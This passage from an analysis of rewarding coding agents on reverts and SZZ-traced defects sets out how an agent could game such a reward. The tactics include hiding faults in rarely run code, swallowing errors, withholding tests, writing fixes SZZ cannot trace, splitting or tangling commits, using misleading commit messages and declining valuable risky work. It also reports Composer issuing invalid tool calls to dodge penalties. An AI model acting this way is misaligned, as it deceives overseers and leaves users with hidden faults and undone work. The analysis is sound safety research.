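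Older data show that some faults trigger far more easily than others. E. N. Adams's 1984 paper *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* covered nine applications that ran on IBM mainframes between 1975 and 1980. According to The Shape of Code, Adams grouped the reported faults into eight intervals, from 20 months to 50,000 months. The longest is more than 4,000 years, which only makes sense as the average running time per failure, added up over many machines.

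On a single machine, a fault that appears on average once every 20 months has a 14% chance of appearing within three months, while one that appears on average once every 50,000 months has a 0.006% chance. If 1,000 machines run the software, the first fault is practically certain to appear in that time, but the second still has only about a 6% chance. Even heavily used software can therefore contain faults that would not appear within any practical observation window.

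The record of fixes may also partly reflect which code users run. Gu, Han, Kim and Zhang studied successive releases of four software systems and found that a file is more likely to need a fix in the next release if files connected to it by function calls have needed fixes. They attribute this to mistakes spreading between neighboring files. The Shape of Code offers another explanation, that people who run one part of a call chain probably run the rest of it, so faults in connected code are found together. The data cover whole files, and telling the two explanations apart would take data on individual functions.

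### How long defects stay hidden

In mature open-source projects, defects often go undiscovered for a long time. *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction* (Falessi, Ahluwalia and Di Penta, 2021) studied more than 4,000 defects across 600 releases of 19 Apache Software Foundation projects. In that paper, a defect is *dormant* if developers discover it several releases after it entered the code. *On the Need of Removing Last Releases of Data* (Ahluwalia, Di Penta and Falessi, 2020) reports that most defects in these projects stayed dormant for more than 20% of the project's releases. In most of the projects, more than a quarter of the defective classes (units of code in languages such as Java) still appeared free of defects after the researchers set aside the newest half of the releases.

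A class with only dormant defects looks clean to anyone who labels it too early. In the Apache project BookKeeper, one class looked sound at the time of releases 7 and 8, but a bug discovered after release 11 showed that it had already been defective in both. The author of that bug would have earned full credit under $R$ if the window had closed before release 11.

Falessi and colleagues also measured how early labels affect software that predicts defects. They trained 15 kinds of classifier twice, once with the labels available at the time and once with labels corrected by hindsight. The early labels reduced every classifier's recall (the share of truly defective classes it flags) but had no significant effect on precision (the share of flagged classes that are truly defective). Recall improved by about 30% when the researchers excluded from the training data the classes that looked clean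 in the most recent release.

A model trained to predict penalties would learn from the same kind of premature label, and the Apache result suggests that it would mostly err by passing faulty code. The study didn't use its classifiers to reward an agent, so it can't show how an agent would respond.

When Linux kernel developers fix a bug, they often add a "Fixes" tag that names the commit that introduced the bug, so nobody has to infer the link with SZZ. *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, an analysis on the website of the investment firm Pebblebed, matched 125,183 bugs to their fixes. The bugs lasted 2.1 years on average, with a median of 0.7 years, so more than half would have outlasted a 90-day window. The data include only bugs that somebody eventually found.

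*Bugs and fixes in the kernel history* (Corbet, 2022) provides an independent check. Version 6.0 of the kernel contained 2,784 fixes with such tags. Only 672 of them (24%) repaired bugs introduced during the same development cycle, which lasted roughly ten weeks. In 2022 developers were still fixing bugs from before April 2005.

Pebblebed also broke the lifetimes down by part of the kernel and by type of bug:

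| Part of the kernel or type of bug | Bugs | Average lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| CAN drivers (a communication system used in vehicles) | 446 | 4.2 years |
| SCTP (a specialized network protocol) | 279 | 4.0 years |
| GPU (graphics) drivers | 5,212 | 1.4 years |
| BPF (small programs that run inside the kernel) | 959 | 1.1 years |
| Race conditions | 1,188 | 5.1 years |
| Integer overflows | 298 | 3.9 years |
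| Null-pointer errors | 4,931 | 2.2 years |

A race condition is a fault that appears only when two operations overlap in a particular way, so the code can run correctly many times before it fails. The analysis suggests that CAN and SCTP bugs last longer because these are niche technologies with less testing, and that developers catch GPU and BPF bugs sooner because of dedicated fuzzing (feeding software large numbers of generated inputs to provoke failures). It includes the caveat that these correlations don't establish causes. Only about 28% of the kernel's fix commits carry a proper tag, and the analysis classified bug types by keywords in commit messages.

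The age of the code complicates the comparison further. Pebblebed reports that developers found none of the recorded bugs from 2010 within a year but 69% of those from 2022, and treats this as real progress, likely due to better tools. But Corbet notes that the current form of the tag first appeared in October 2013. A bug from 2010 fixed in 2011 would generally have no such tag, so the 2010 figures consist mostly of bugs that had survived for about three years. For the same reason, any part of the kernel with a lot of code from before 2013 will show longer average bug lifetimes. The threefold gap between CAN and GPU drivers is what we would expect if exposure matters, but it doesn't measure how much exposure matters.

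One of the kernel's bugs shows how specific the triggering conditions can be. In August 2006, a fix for a deadlock in netfilter, which filters network traffic, introduced a memory leak that lasted until August 2025. The developer who repaired the leak could reproduce it by running a particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes. With a 90-day window, the 2006 change would have received full credit for fixing the deadlock and no penalty for the leak.

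### Quiet places and rare triggers

None of these studies shows an agent choosing code for its low exposure. They cover mature software, most of it written by people who weren't rewarded based on reverts or defects. How an agent might exploit low exposure therefore has to be inferred from the incentives.

An agent can often choose where to make an edit, even though it usually can't choose its task. Suppose a shop's customer reports being charged the wrong price for one unusual bundle. The agent could correct the shared pricing function, which runs 50,000 times a day, or add a special case that runs only for that bundle, about five times a day. If either edit introduces a fault that triggers once in 1,000 runs, the fault is practically certain to appear within 90 days in the shared function, but has only a 36% chance of appearing in the special case. The agent is therefore much less likely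 to be penalized if it adds the special case, even if this leaves the shared function charging the wrong price for other bundles that nobody has reported yet.

The agent could estimate exposure without usage statistics by looking at function names such as `restore_backup` or `legacy_export`, test-coverage reports, and the number of places that call a function. A feature flag, a setting that turns new code on or off, can show that a path is currently inactive. As with sparse logging, training could also instill the habit without the agent representing exposure.

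Good engineers also keep risky edits small and release new features behind flags, so an agent's preference for rarely executed code doesn't prove that it is gaming the reward. It would be stronger evidence if the agent added special cases where fixing shared code would clearly be better, and did so more often as training on the penalty continued.

Leaving faults that seldom trigger is a separate habit because it can occur even in the busiest code. The checkout runs all day, but a particular fault may appear only when an order has two discounts, a foreign address and a payment that arrives at the same moment as a cancellation. An agent has a limited number of steps for checking its work. If it could prevent equally many bugs of either kind, the lifetimes of bugs in the kernel suggest that it would avoid more penalties by checking for null-pointer errors than for race conditions. Training could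 then produce an agent that handles missing values carefully but pays little attention to timing.

That pattern would be hard to interpret too. Ordinary testing removes the faults that trigger most often, so the faults left in carefully written code tend to be the rare ones. Replacing a fault that affects one customer in ten with one that affects one in 10,000 is also an improvement for most purposes. The replacement becomes a problem when the rare failure does much more harm, or when the agent could have prevented it with little effort but had learned in training not to.

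### Failures that nobody notices

An agent can also leave a fault in busy code and make its failures quiet. Suppose the checkout gets tax rates from an outside service, and the agent's code sends badly formatted addresses that the service rejects. The agent could write:

```python
try:
    rate = tax_service.lookup(address)
except Exception:
    rate = 0.0
```

The `except` line catches every kind of error, and the code then continues with a tax rate of zero. Programmers call this *swallowing* an error. If the code didn't do this, the checkout would stop with an error message, customers would complain within minutes, and the team would probably revert the change. Instead, customers complete their orders without paying tax, and the shop may not find out until an audit. A more plausible default, such as last month's rate, would be even harder to notice because most of the totals would look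 right.

Sometimes a default is the right choice. A shop may prefer to show a generic product image when the real one fails to load, and a customer with a broken connection may be better off with slightly old data than with none. How good the handler is depends on whether the default is safe and whether the code records the failure for someone to investigate, and $R$ measures neither.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops the theory of a closely related case, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in which people judge from partial observations. In RLHF, people compare pairs of attempts and the trainer infers a reward from their choices. Most earlier analyses assumed that these people could see everything the model did.

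In their main example, an agent has to install Nvidia graphics drivers and then CUDA, a toolkit for running computations on Nvidia chips. The human evaluator sees only a log. The agent can skip the CUDA installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it while sending any error messages to `/dev/null`, which discards them. If the log contains no message about CUDA, the evaluator has to guess whether the agent skipped the step or hid a failure. An evaluator who too readily assumes the agent skipped the step will prefer the silent log to one with a visible error, and training on those preferences teaches the agent to hide errors.

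A simplified calculation shows how suspicious the evaluator needs to be. Let a skipped installation be worth 0, a visible failure $-f$ and a hidden failure $-(f + h)$, where $h$ is the extra harm from hiding it. Let $p$ be the evaluator's probability that silence conceals a failure. To the evaluator, a silent log is worth $-p(f + h)$ on average, so hiding a failure looks better than showing it whenever

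$$p < \frac{f}{f + h}$$

With $f = 5$ and $h = 1$, the agent gets more reward by hiding errors unless the evaluator is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. If the extra harm $h$ rises to 5, the threshold drops to 50%. In small simulations with an artificial evaluator, Lang and colleagues found that the trained agent stopped hiding errors exactly where their theory predicted.

They define two ways that such training can go wrong. Let $G$ be the true value of an attempt and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the value that the evaluator expects it to have, given the observations. The evaluator's overestimation and underestimation are

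$$E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to a reference policy, if it increases the evaluator's average overestimation and looks better to the evaluator. It shows *overjustification* if it reduces the evaluator's average underestimation but does worse in reality. In an example of overjustification, an agent installs the Python library NumPy, and the default log shows nothing when the installation succeeds. If the evaluator is too suspicious of empty logs, the agent learns to prove that it did the work by producing verbose logs that the evaluator would rather not read.

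Their central theorem covers a policy that is optimal for appearances but not in reality. Compared with a policy that is truly optimal but doesn't look optimal, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is fairly simple. If $J$ is a policy's average true value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average apparent value, the definitions give

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar E^+ - \bar E^-$$

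where the bars mark averages under the policy. The policy that optimizes appearances has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly optimal one. That is possible only if its average overestimation is higher, its average underestimation is lower, or both.

A reward based on reverts and defects is an extreme case of this. $R$ has the same effect as an evaluator who is certain that silence means success, so $p$ is zero and the agent gains by hiding any failure that would lower its reward if visible. Overjustification is less of a concern, because a merged change that draws no complaint already earns the maximum reward. An agent might still write long explanations or defensive logs to avoid undeserved blame.

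Knowing what the evaluator believes doesn't always solve the problem. Lang and colleagues tried a version of RLHF that accounts for the evaluator's beliefs. It found the optimal behavior in three of four test cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, but the resulting agent still hid errors in the fourth, a version of the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's choices can't reveal how much worse it is to suppress them. A trainer who adjusted $R$ for exposure would lack similar information wherever failures leave no trace in the records.

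The theorem describes policies that are optimal for the learned reward, and it assumes unlimited comparison data and observations that depend in a fixed way on what happened. A penalty that arrives weeks late is unlikely to bring an agent close to that optimum. The theorem therefore shows which direction $R$ pushes an agent, but not how far a real agent would move.

### What the tests leave out

Automated tests can expose defects in code that users rarely run. Many projects run their whole test suite on every proposed change, so a line that the tests execute may run dozens of times a day. If no test executes a line, a fault in it goes unnoticed until a user triggers it or someone spots it by reading the code carefully.

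*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of agents' merged code the tests execute, by running the test suites for 213 Java and 1,664 Python pull requests. The projects' existing tests executed 61.5% of the lines that agents added in Java, but only 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the existing tests executed none of the added lines.

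Code that handles errors had particularly low coverage. Tests, including the agents' own, left unexecuted 81.0% of the lines that agents added in Python's try-catch blocks, which intercept errors as in the tax example. The figure for Java was 86.0%. These are the lines where an agent would swallow an error or return a misleading default, so both tests and users would usually miss a quiet failure there.

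The Python figure is based on 1,356 lines and the Java figure on only 43. Tests also missed much of the other Python code, including 73.6% of method calls and 63.1% of assignments, so error handling was only somewhat worse than the rest. The gap was larger in Java, where tests missed 16.1% of assignments. To execute an error handler, a test has to make something fail on purpose, which is extra work for anyone writing tests.

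Among pull requests that changed both code and tests, the agents' tests increased coverage of the new code in only 35.9% of cases in Java and 22.5% in Python. Some of the Java changes already had full coverage, so new tests couldn't increase it. In Python, about three quarters of the pull requests that showed no gain did add new tests, but those tests didn't execute any more lines of the agent's change. A reviewer who sees new tests could easily assume that they check the new code.

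Dipongkor and colleagues didn't compare agents with people, so their figures can't show that agents avoid tests. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Testing with Coding Agents*, using 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java repositories. They compared pull requests that showed signs of agent involvement with others from the same repository, adjusting for the size of the change. In the 95 repositories they could build, they detected no difference in how well tests covered the production code. In pull requests that contained only tests, the agent-supported tests covered 11.1 percentage points less of the classes they exercised, but that result comes from just 11 repositories.

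The agent-supported pull requests were also more likely to include changes to tests, with odds 1.65 times as high, and less likely to delete existing tests. An agent trying to avoid a penalty for defects would probably do the opposite. These agents probably had no such penalty to avoid, so the figures are more useful as a baseline for agents that developers might later train with one.

Current agents seem to respond more to visible failures than to silent ones. Milanese and colleagues describe a benchmark study by Shang and colleagues of three coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode. The agents could repair tests that failed after a code change. They did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the updated behavior, because failed runs drive the agents' working loop. The study involved no delayed penalty, but this weakness closely resembles neglecting faults that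 produce no signal.

A penalty on traced defects could also change what an agent does with its tests. Running tests before the merge helps the agent, since it can fix any fault they reveal without a penalty. Adding those tests to the project is riskier, because other developers will keep running them, perhaps with new data or alongside new code, and may expose a fault while the window is still open. The agent would earn the most reward under $R$ by testing its change thoroughly but leaving the tests out of the pull request, unless the maintainers refuse to merge code without them.

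## How does the shape of a change decide which commit is blamed?

SZZ, the standard method for tracing a fault to a commit, follows lines of code back through the version history and doesn't examine what caused the fault. Which commit it blames therefore depends on how the original change and the later fix are laid out, and an agent may write both.

### Tracing a bug line by line

SZZ takes its name from Jacek Śliwerski, Thomas Zimmermann and Andreas Zeller, who published it in 2005. To see how it works, suppose four commits shape the function that adds up an order in the online shop:

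| Commit | Month | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| A | January | A developer writes the function |
| B | March | The agent adds a discount |
| C | April | Another developer changes how the last line adds tax |
| D | June | A developer fixes the discount |

Just before commit D, the code looks like this, with the commit that last changed each line on the right:

```python
def total(cart, discount):                      # B
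    price = sum(item.price for item in cart)    # A
    price -= discount * len(cart)               # B
    return price * (1 + TAX_RATE)               # C
```

The agent's code subtracts the discount once per item instead of once per order. In May, the shop's accountant files a bug report, and commit D changes the faulty line to `price -= discount`. SZZ then works as follows:

1. Find the fix. The message of commit D mentions the bug report, so SZZ treats D as a fix.
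2. List the lines that the fix removes or alters. Here there is only the discount line.
3. Look up which commit last changed those lines. The command `git blame` gives this for every line of a file, and for the discount line it gives commit B.
4. Filter the candidates. SZZ normally drops commits made after the bug report, since they can't have caused the bug. Commit B is from March, so it stays, and the agent gets the penalty.

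SZZ gets this case right, but its first step, matching a bug report to the commit that fixed it, often fails. *PR-SZZ* (Bludau and Pretschner, 2022) tested this step on 17,431 bug reports from six open-source projects. The original approach, with updated rules for reading commit messages, found a fix for only 35% of the reports. The paper's own version, which also follows links between bug reports and pull requests, found a fix for 62%. Some of the other reports probably never led to a fix. Still, if an agent repaired its own bug under the message "Simplify discount handling", the original approach could miss the repair and so fail to trace the bug to the commit that introduced it.

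### Faults that line tracing misses

Small changes to the example can make the later steps fail. Suppose the agent subtracts the discount correctly but doesn't check whether it exceeds the price, so some orders have a negative total. The fix only adds a line, `price = max(price, 0)`, so SZZ has no removed line to trace and nobody gets a penalty.

Suppose the function already had that check and the agent deleted it while shortening the code. `git blame` can't identify a commit that only deletes lines, because it only covers lines still in the file. The fix will probably put the line back, and SZZ can't trace a fix that only adds lines.

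SZZ can also blame a later edit that didn't introduce the bug. If a colleague renames `price` to `amount` throughout the function in April, the rename becomes the last change to the faulty discount line, so SZZ blames the rename.

The cause may also be in another file. Suppose the agent changes the coupon code so that it stores discounts in cents instead of euros, but forgets to update `total`. The fix changes a line in `total` to divide the discount by 100. SZZ then blames the commit that last edited that line before the fix, although the line was correct until the agent changed the other file.

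These failures are common in real code. In *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023) ran six versions of SZZ on 76,046 Linux kernel fixes and checked the results against the developers' "Fixes" tags. Every version had a precision (the share of blamed commits that introduced the bug) and a recall (the share of bug-introducing commits that it found) between 0.40 and 0.60. The original SZZ had the highest recall, at 0.58, with a precision of 0.42. R-SZZ, which keeps only the most recent candidate commit, had the highest precision, at 0.59, with a recall of 0.45.

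They also sorted the fixes by what happened when they applied the original SZZ:

| Result of the original SZZ | Share of fixes |
|---|---|
| Found every bug-introducing commit | 57.66% |
| Found some but not all | 1.32% |
| Failed because the fix removes no lines | 17.47% |
| Failed because the bug-introducing commit added no lines | 0.47% |
| Missed a commit further back in the history of the same lines | 4.10% |
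| Missed a commit elsewhere in the history of the same function | 6.57% |
| Missed a commit elsewhere in the history of the same file | 5.21% |
| Missed a commit in another file | 7.20% |

More than 13% of the bug-introducing commits share no file with the fix. That is higher than the 7.20% in the table, presumably because some of those fixes also remove no lines and so appear in an earlier row. One kernel bug closely resembles the coupon example. A commit changed a constant that several files used, so each file needed a unit conversion, and the commit's author missed one file.

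Errors in the developers' tags explain little of this. When Lyu and colleagues checked 383 of the tags by hand, 81% clearly pointed to the cause of the bug and only 2% seemed unrelated to it. Most of the rest involved partial fixes, borderline cases or code that the researchers didn't know well enough to judge.

The rates vary between projects. An earlier study of 12 Apache projects found that a median of 7.64% of fixes removed no lines, less than half the Linux figure. Commits that only delete lines made up 0.7% of the bug-introducing commits in Linux, but 9.5% of those in a smaller collection from many GitHub projects.

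Researchers have patched several of these gaps, usually by accepting more false suspects. When a fix only adds lines, some versions of SZZ trace the whole surrounding block or function. In the shop example, that would make commits A, B and C all suspects for the missing check. Lyu and colleagues also tried following each line back to its first appearance and treating every commit along the way as a suspect. This found the culprit in 3,115 of the 17,552 fixes where SZZ had failed despite having lines to trace, but it also flagged many commits that hadn't introduced the bug.

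An agent has the most control over tracing when it repairs its own bugs, as agents often do. Instead of correcting the discount line, such an agent could leave it alone and add another line below it:

```python
    price -= discount * len(cart)
    price += discount * (len(cart) - 1)
```

The total is now right, and the fix removes no lines, so SZZ can't trace the bug to anyone. This leaves worse code than a plain correction would, because the next reader has to work out why the two lines partly cancel. No study has shown an agent doing this to avoid blame. But agents do sometimes patch around a fault for other reasons, so a penalty based on SZZ could strengthen an existing habit.

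SZZ can also penalize an agent for other people's faults. An agent that reformats a 500-line file becomes the last to have changed every line, including any that were already faulty. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) reports that 6.5% of the changes SZZ wrongly flags reorganize code without altering its behavior. Some versions of SZZ skip such changes, but they rely on detection tools that are specific to one programming language, usually Java. An agent trained with basic SZZ would therefore have a reason to avoid tidying old code.

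### Splitting one change into many

Suppose the agent's work on discounts has ten parts, and one of them contains a fault that somebody finds and traces correctly. If the agent submits everything as a single commit, 100% of its commits are faulty. Submitting each part as a separate commit lowers that to 10%, even though the shop ends up with the same code and the same bug.

The reward $R$ gives credit for each merged change. If the agent spreads the work over $k$ merged changes and one of them draws a defect penalty with weight $\lambda_D$, then

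$$\text{total reward} = k - \lambda_D, \qquad \text{average reward per change} = 1 - \frac{\lambda_D}{k}$$

If each change earns 1 and a traced defect subtracts 2, an agent that submits the work as a single change earns −1. If it splits the same work into ten changes, it earns 8 in total, or 0.8 per change. If the trainer instead gives one credit for the finished task and subtracts 2 for the defect, the agent earns −1 either way. Scoring by task is therefore one possible remedy.

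The dilution is weaker when a fix touches several of the pieces. If the developer who fixes the discount changes lines from three of the ten commits, SZZ blames all three. The agent then earns 10 − 6 = 4 in total, an average of 0.4 per commit, which is still much better than −1.

Most of the gain from splitting also comes early, because the agent earns the nine extra credits when its changes merge. It can learn that splitting raises its reward without waiting weeks for a defect report or knowing anything about SZZ. So even if an agent learns very little from late, noisy penalties, it can still learn to game a reward that counts merged changes.

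How the agent has to split its work depends on what the trainer counts. Under $R$, it would need ten separate pull requests. If the trainer scored commits, ten commits inside one pull request might be enough. But many teams *squash* a pull request when they merge it, combining its commits into one. As Bludau and Pretschner explain, the main history then no longer shows how the work developed inside the pull request. Squashing would undo this form of splitting, although a trainer could recover the original commits from the pull request and score those.

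All of this follows from the arithmetic, but no published experiment has trained an agent on such a reward and counted its commits. Even a high count would be weak evidence of gaming, because small commits are good practice. Reviewers can read them more carefully, and a team can undo one without losing the rest. They also make a fault easier to trace, so the agent is more likely to be blamed accurately.

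A stronger sign would be commits that make no sense alone, such as one that adds half a function and breaks the build until the next commit. Trainers could also check whether the number of commits per task grows during training while the number of faults per task stays the same. An agent that splits its work to improve quality should also produce fewer faults.

### Mixing unrelated edits

A tangled commit combines edits made for different purposes. Suppose commit D fixes the discount and also moves the tax calculation into a new function, which alters the last line of `total`. SZZ now finds two altered lines and blames commits B and C, although the developer who wrote C did nothing wrong.

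The agent's penalty depends on how the trainer handles multiple suspects. If each gets the full penalty, commit C's author is penalized too, but the agent gains nothing. If the suspects split one penalty of 2 equally, the agent loses only 1. If the fix included nine unrelated lines from nine other commits, the agent would lose 0.2. R-SZZ blames the most recent suspect, so it would blame only commit C, which is from April, and the agent would get no penalty for its March commit. L-SZZ blames the suspect that changed the most lines, which gives the agent a reason to keep its commits smaller than everyone else's.

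An agent fixing its own bug could exploit R-SZZ by also tidying a line that someone else changed recently. As with sparse logging, training could reinforce this habit without the agent planning it.

False suspects are already common without any such incentive. Bludau and Pretschner's pull-request version of SZZ produced an average of 4.19 suspects per fix, and as many as 108. When they checked 300 fixes by hand, only 14 had more than one true cause. Choosing a single suspect raised precision from 0.30 to 0.50 but lowered recall from 0.68 to 0.39.

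Some versions of SZZ deal with tangling by discarding commits. AG-SZZ ignores fixes that change an unusually large number of files, and Bludau and Pretschner limit the number of files and lines in a fix. Lyu and colleagues note that filters can also remove a tangled commit from the list of suspects, even when it did introduce the bug. These rules make sense for researchers who want clean data, but in a reward they remove the penalty when a commit is large enough, so an agent could avoid blame by including a one-line repair in a cleanup of 60 files. Bundling can also make a faulty change harder to revert.

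People often tangle their commits, so tangling alone is weak evidence that an agent is gaming its reward. Herzig and Zeller (2013), who introduced the term, examined 3,047 bug-fixing commits in five Java projects. They judged 298 to be tangled and 251 not, and couldn't decide on the other 2,498. They estimated that at least 15% were tangled. Later studies that counted whole commits found that 17% and 22% were tangled. Among studies that counted the files changed in bug fixes, one found 28% and another found 32% to 50%.

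*A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2020) examines the individual lines changed in 3,498 commits that fixed 2,328 bugs in 28 Java projects. Four people labeled each line, and a label counted only if at least three agreed. Between 17% and 32% of the changed lines corrected the bug. Most of the others were in tests, documentation and similar files, which SZZ can exclude by file name.

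In production code, 66% to 87% of the changed lines corrected the bug. The rest either did something else or were lines the labelers couldn't classify. Even experienced programmers often disagreed about whether an edit was part of the fix, so a trainer who tried to penalize mixing other edits into a fix would have trouble measuring it.

### What better tracing leaves over

Much of this trouble comes from relying on `git blame`, and newer tools rely on it far less. Risse and Böhme used a language-model agent to find the commit to blame. In the simpler of their two designs, the agent receives the fix, its commit message and every earlier commit to the files the fix changed. It picks short strings from the fix, typically about 20 characters long, searches the earlier commits for them and reads the matches.

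On 200 fixes from the Linux data, this agent reached an F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.64 for the best previous method and 0.54 for the original SZZ. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are. The agent scored 0.82 on 100 fixes published after the model's training data ended, so it can't simply have memorized the answers.

The agent can also handle bugs caused by missing checks. One kernel fix added three lines to guard against a null pointer and removed none, so SZZ would have had no deleted lines to trace. The agent searched for the name of the function and found the commit that had introduced it.

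*AGENTSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tool built from a smaller model and five search commands. It scored 0.748 on 1,500 Linux fixes. When the fix removed no lines, AgentSZZ found 64.2% of the bug-introducing commits, compared with 39.9% for the previous best method. When the cause was in another file, it found 42.7%, compared with 16.4%.

*Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026), the newest study, gave the coding agent Claude Code a whole repository and a simple request to find the commit that introduced the bug. On 79 Java fixes, Claude Code scored 0.771, compared with 0.696 for the simpler agent from Risse and Böhme. Each attempt cost 17 cents on average. The researchers then examined the 22 fixes on which Claude Code had disagreed with the official answer in at least one of three attempts. Claude Code was wrong in six cases, the official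 answer was wrong in seven, and nine were ambiguous. After the researchers corrected or dropped the doubtful cases, Claude Code scored 0.938 on the remaining 67.

So a trainer could now trace most ordinary bugs correctly and cheaply, and tricks that work only on `git blame`, such as the pair of canceling discount lines, would probably stop increasing the reward. But these scores come from code whose authors had no reason to avoid blame. Training on the penalty could change which kinds of fault an agent produces, and the tools trace some kinds much less accurately than others.

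The clearest example is a fault that surfaces in a different file from the change that caused it. The tool by Risse and Böhme searches only the files that the fix touches, so it can't find the commit that introduced the fault in 5.5% to 13.2% of cases, depending on the dataset. AgentSZZ can search other files but still misses more than half of these commits. Such faults made up 13.9% of its Linux cases, and its overall recall of 71.1% implies a recall of about 76% on the rest.

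If an agent's habits doubled the share of such faults to 27.9% without changing the total number of faults, AgentSZZ would trace 66.5% of all faults instead of 71.1%, and penalties would fall by about 6%. With the original SZZ, which finds almost no faults of this kind, penalties would fall by about 16%.

Better tracing also makes the habit harder to learn. If one change in ten contains a fault that somebody finds, it takes about 110 merged changes per group to tell the two kinds of fault apart by their penalties with the original SZZ, and about 800 with AgentSZZ. A well-organized program also spreads related code over several files, so training would have to separate this small advantage from the many ordinary reasons for choosing where to put code. Training could plausibly produce some of this habit, but splitting would raise the reward far more if the reward counted merged changes.

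Other errors come from choosing between similar commits. In a sample of 50 mistakes, AgentSZZ blamed a plausible commit close to the true one in 24 cases and a later, related commit in 11. It reported high confidence in 40 of the 50, so a trainer couldn't remove most of these mistakes by discarding uncertain answers. An agent that splits its work into several commits gives such a tool more similar commits to confuse. This matters little if those commits all belong to one task and the trainer scores by task, because the penalty falls on the same task whichever commit the tool blames.

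Greater accuracy can't resolve cases where two commits share responsibility. In four of the ambiguous cases that Kondo and colleagues found, an earlier commit contained a hidden weakness and a later commit used the code in a way that triggered it. The researchers ran a test that passed before the later commit, failed after it, and passed again after the fix.

For example, the agent might write a function that divides a bill among several people and crashes if the number of people is zero. At first, no other code passes it a zero. Two months later, a developer adds a page that does. A trainer who blames the first version to fail a test would penalize the developer, and the agent could keep writing functions that fail when other people use them. AgentSZZ has instructions to blame the commit that introduced the faulty logic, which here is the agent's. Under that rule, though, an agent could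 call other people's fragile code carelessly and leave them with the blame. A well-informed agent could work out which of the two commits each rule exempts.

The newer tools also read commit messages, which the coding agent may have written. Risse and Böhme found that the F1 score of their more elaborate design fell from 0.81 to 0.73 when they withheld the fix's message. When Kondo and colleagues removed every commit message from the history, Claude Code's score fell only from 0.771 to 0.751, a difference that could be due to chance, although it needed a third more commands. Vague messages would therefore give an agent little protection from a capable tool, but misleading ones might work better. If the agent described its new discount code as "Rename variables, no change in behavior", a tool that uses messages to decide which commits to open could skip the commit that introduced the defect.

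## Would an agent avoid risky work that is worth doing?

The simplest way for an agent to avoid a penalty for a change is not to make it, however useful the change would have been. No published experiment has tested whether penalizing reverts teaches an agent to avoid risky work. But Cursor has twice found Composer avoiding work that was likely to lower its reward, and economists have studied the same problem in people.

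### The break-even risk

Suppose a change earns +1 if it survives the observation window and −k if the team reverts it, while doing nothing earns 0. (In the formula for $R$, with reverts as the only penalty, $k = \lambda_V - 1$.) If $p$ is the probability of a revert, the agent can expect to earn

$$(1 - p) - kp = 1 - (1 + k)p$$

which is positive only if

$$p < \frac{1}{1 + k}$$

With $k = 1$, the agent gains on average from any change that is more likely to survive than not, but with $k = 9$ it gains only if the risk of a revert is below 10%. In one study, teams reverted 11.5% of human pull requests. At $k = 9$, an agent with that record would lose an average of 0.15 per change, so it would do better to submit nothing. If it could tell safe changes from risky ones, it would do better still by submitting only the safe ones.

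Most changes survive, so a small penalty for reverts hardly affects the average reward, and a trainer might reasonably choose a high $k$ to make the rare reverts count. But a higher $k$ also increases the amount of work that the agent is better off declining.

Suppose the shop's checkout sometimes charges customers twice when a payment times out, which costs the shop €40,000 a month. The agent could fix this, but there is a 15% chance that the team would have to revert the fix, causing €5,000 of disruption. In the first month alone, the attempt is worth 0.85 × 40,000 − 0.15 × 5,000 = €33,250 on average. With $k = 9$, however, the agent's expected reward for the attempt is −0.5, while its expected reward for correcting a typo on the help page, with a 1% risk of a revert, is 0.9.

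If success is worth $b$ to the shop and a revert costs it $c$, the work is worth attempting whenever

$$p < \frac{b}{b + c}$$

For the double-charging fix, that limit is 89%. The reward sets the limit at 10% for every task, because it includes neither $b$ nor $c$. This is correct only when a revert does nine times as much harm as a success does good. The reward can also be too lenient. A cosmetic cleanup of the payment code might be worth €200 and carry the same €5,000 cost if it fails. The agent should then attempt it only if the risk is below 4%, but under the reward it gains by attempting it even at 8%.

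A smaller penalty helps, but the reward still doesn't depend on how valuable the work is. With $k = 1$, the payment fix earns 0.7 and a typo fix earns 0.98. An agent that chooses its own work and has time for either one payment fix or ten typo fixes would still choose the typo fixes.

This kind of avoidance should also be easier to learn than most of the evasions described so far. Detecting a one-point difference in revert rates required about 15,000 pull requests per group. By the same statistical test, distinguishing an average reward of −0.5 from zero requires about 400 attempts at tasks with a 15% risk. The reward of zero for doing nothing also arrives immediately and without noise. Training can reinforce holding back only if the agent sometimes does it, but current agents already ask questions and leave work unfinished.

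Cursor has deliberately used a threshold like this in a product. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how Cursor trained Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and can show it as a suggestion. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. A suggestion therefore raises Tab's expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If that is a relative increase and the number of opportunities stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so Tab mostly dropped suggestions that users didn't want.

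That result shows that a model can learn from live feedback when to hold back, and that this can be an improvement. But holding back can do more harm when an agent does it, because customers keep paying twice if the agent declines to fix the checkout, while a programmer who gets no suggestion from Tab just keeps typing.

### How Composer avoided penalties

Composer's two incidents both occurred during Cursor's live training on users' reactions, and Jackson and colleagues described them in March 2026.

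The first involved tool calls, the commands that Composer issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to issue an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task, so it never received a negative reward for that task.

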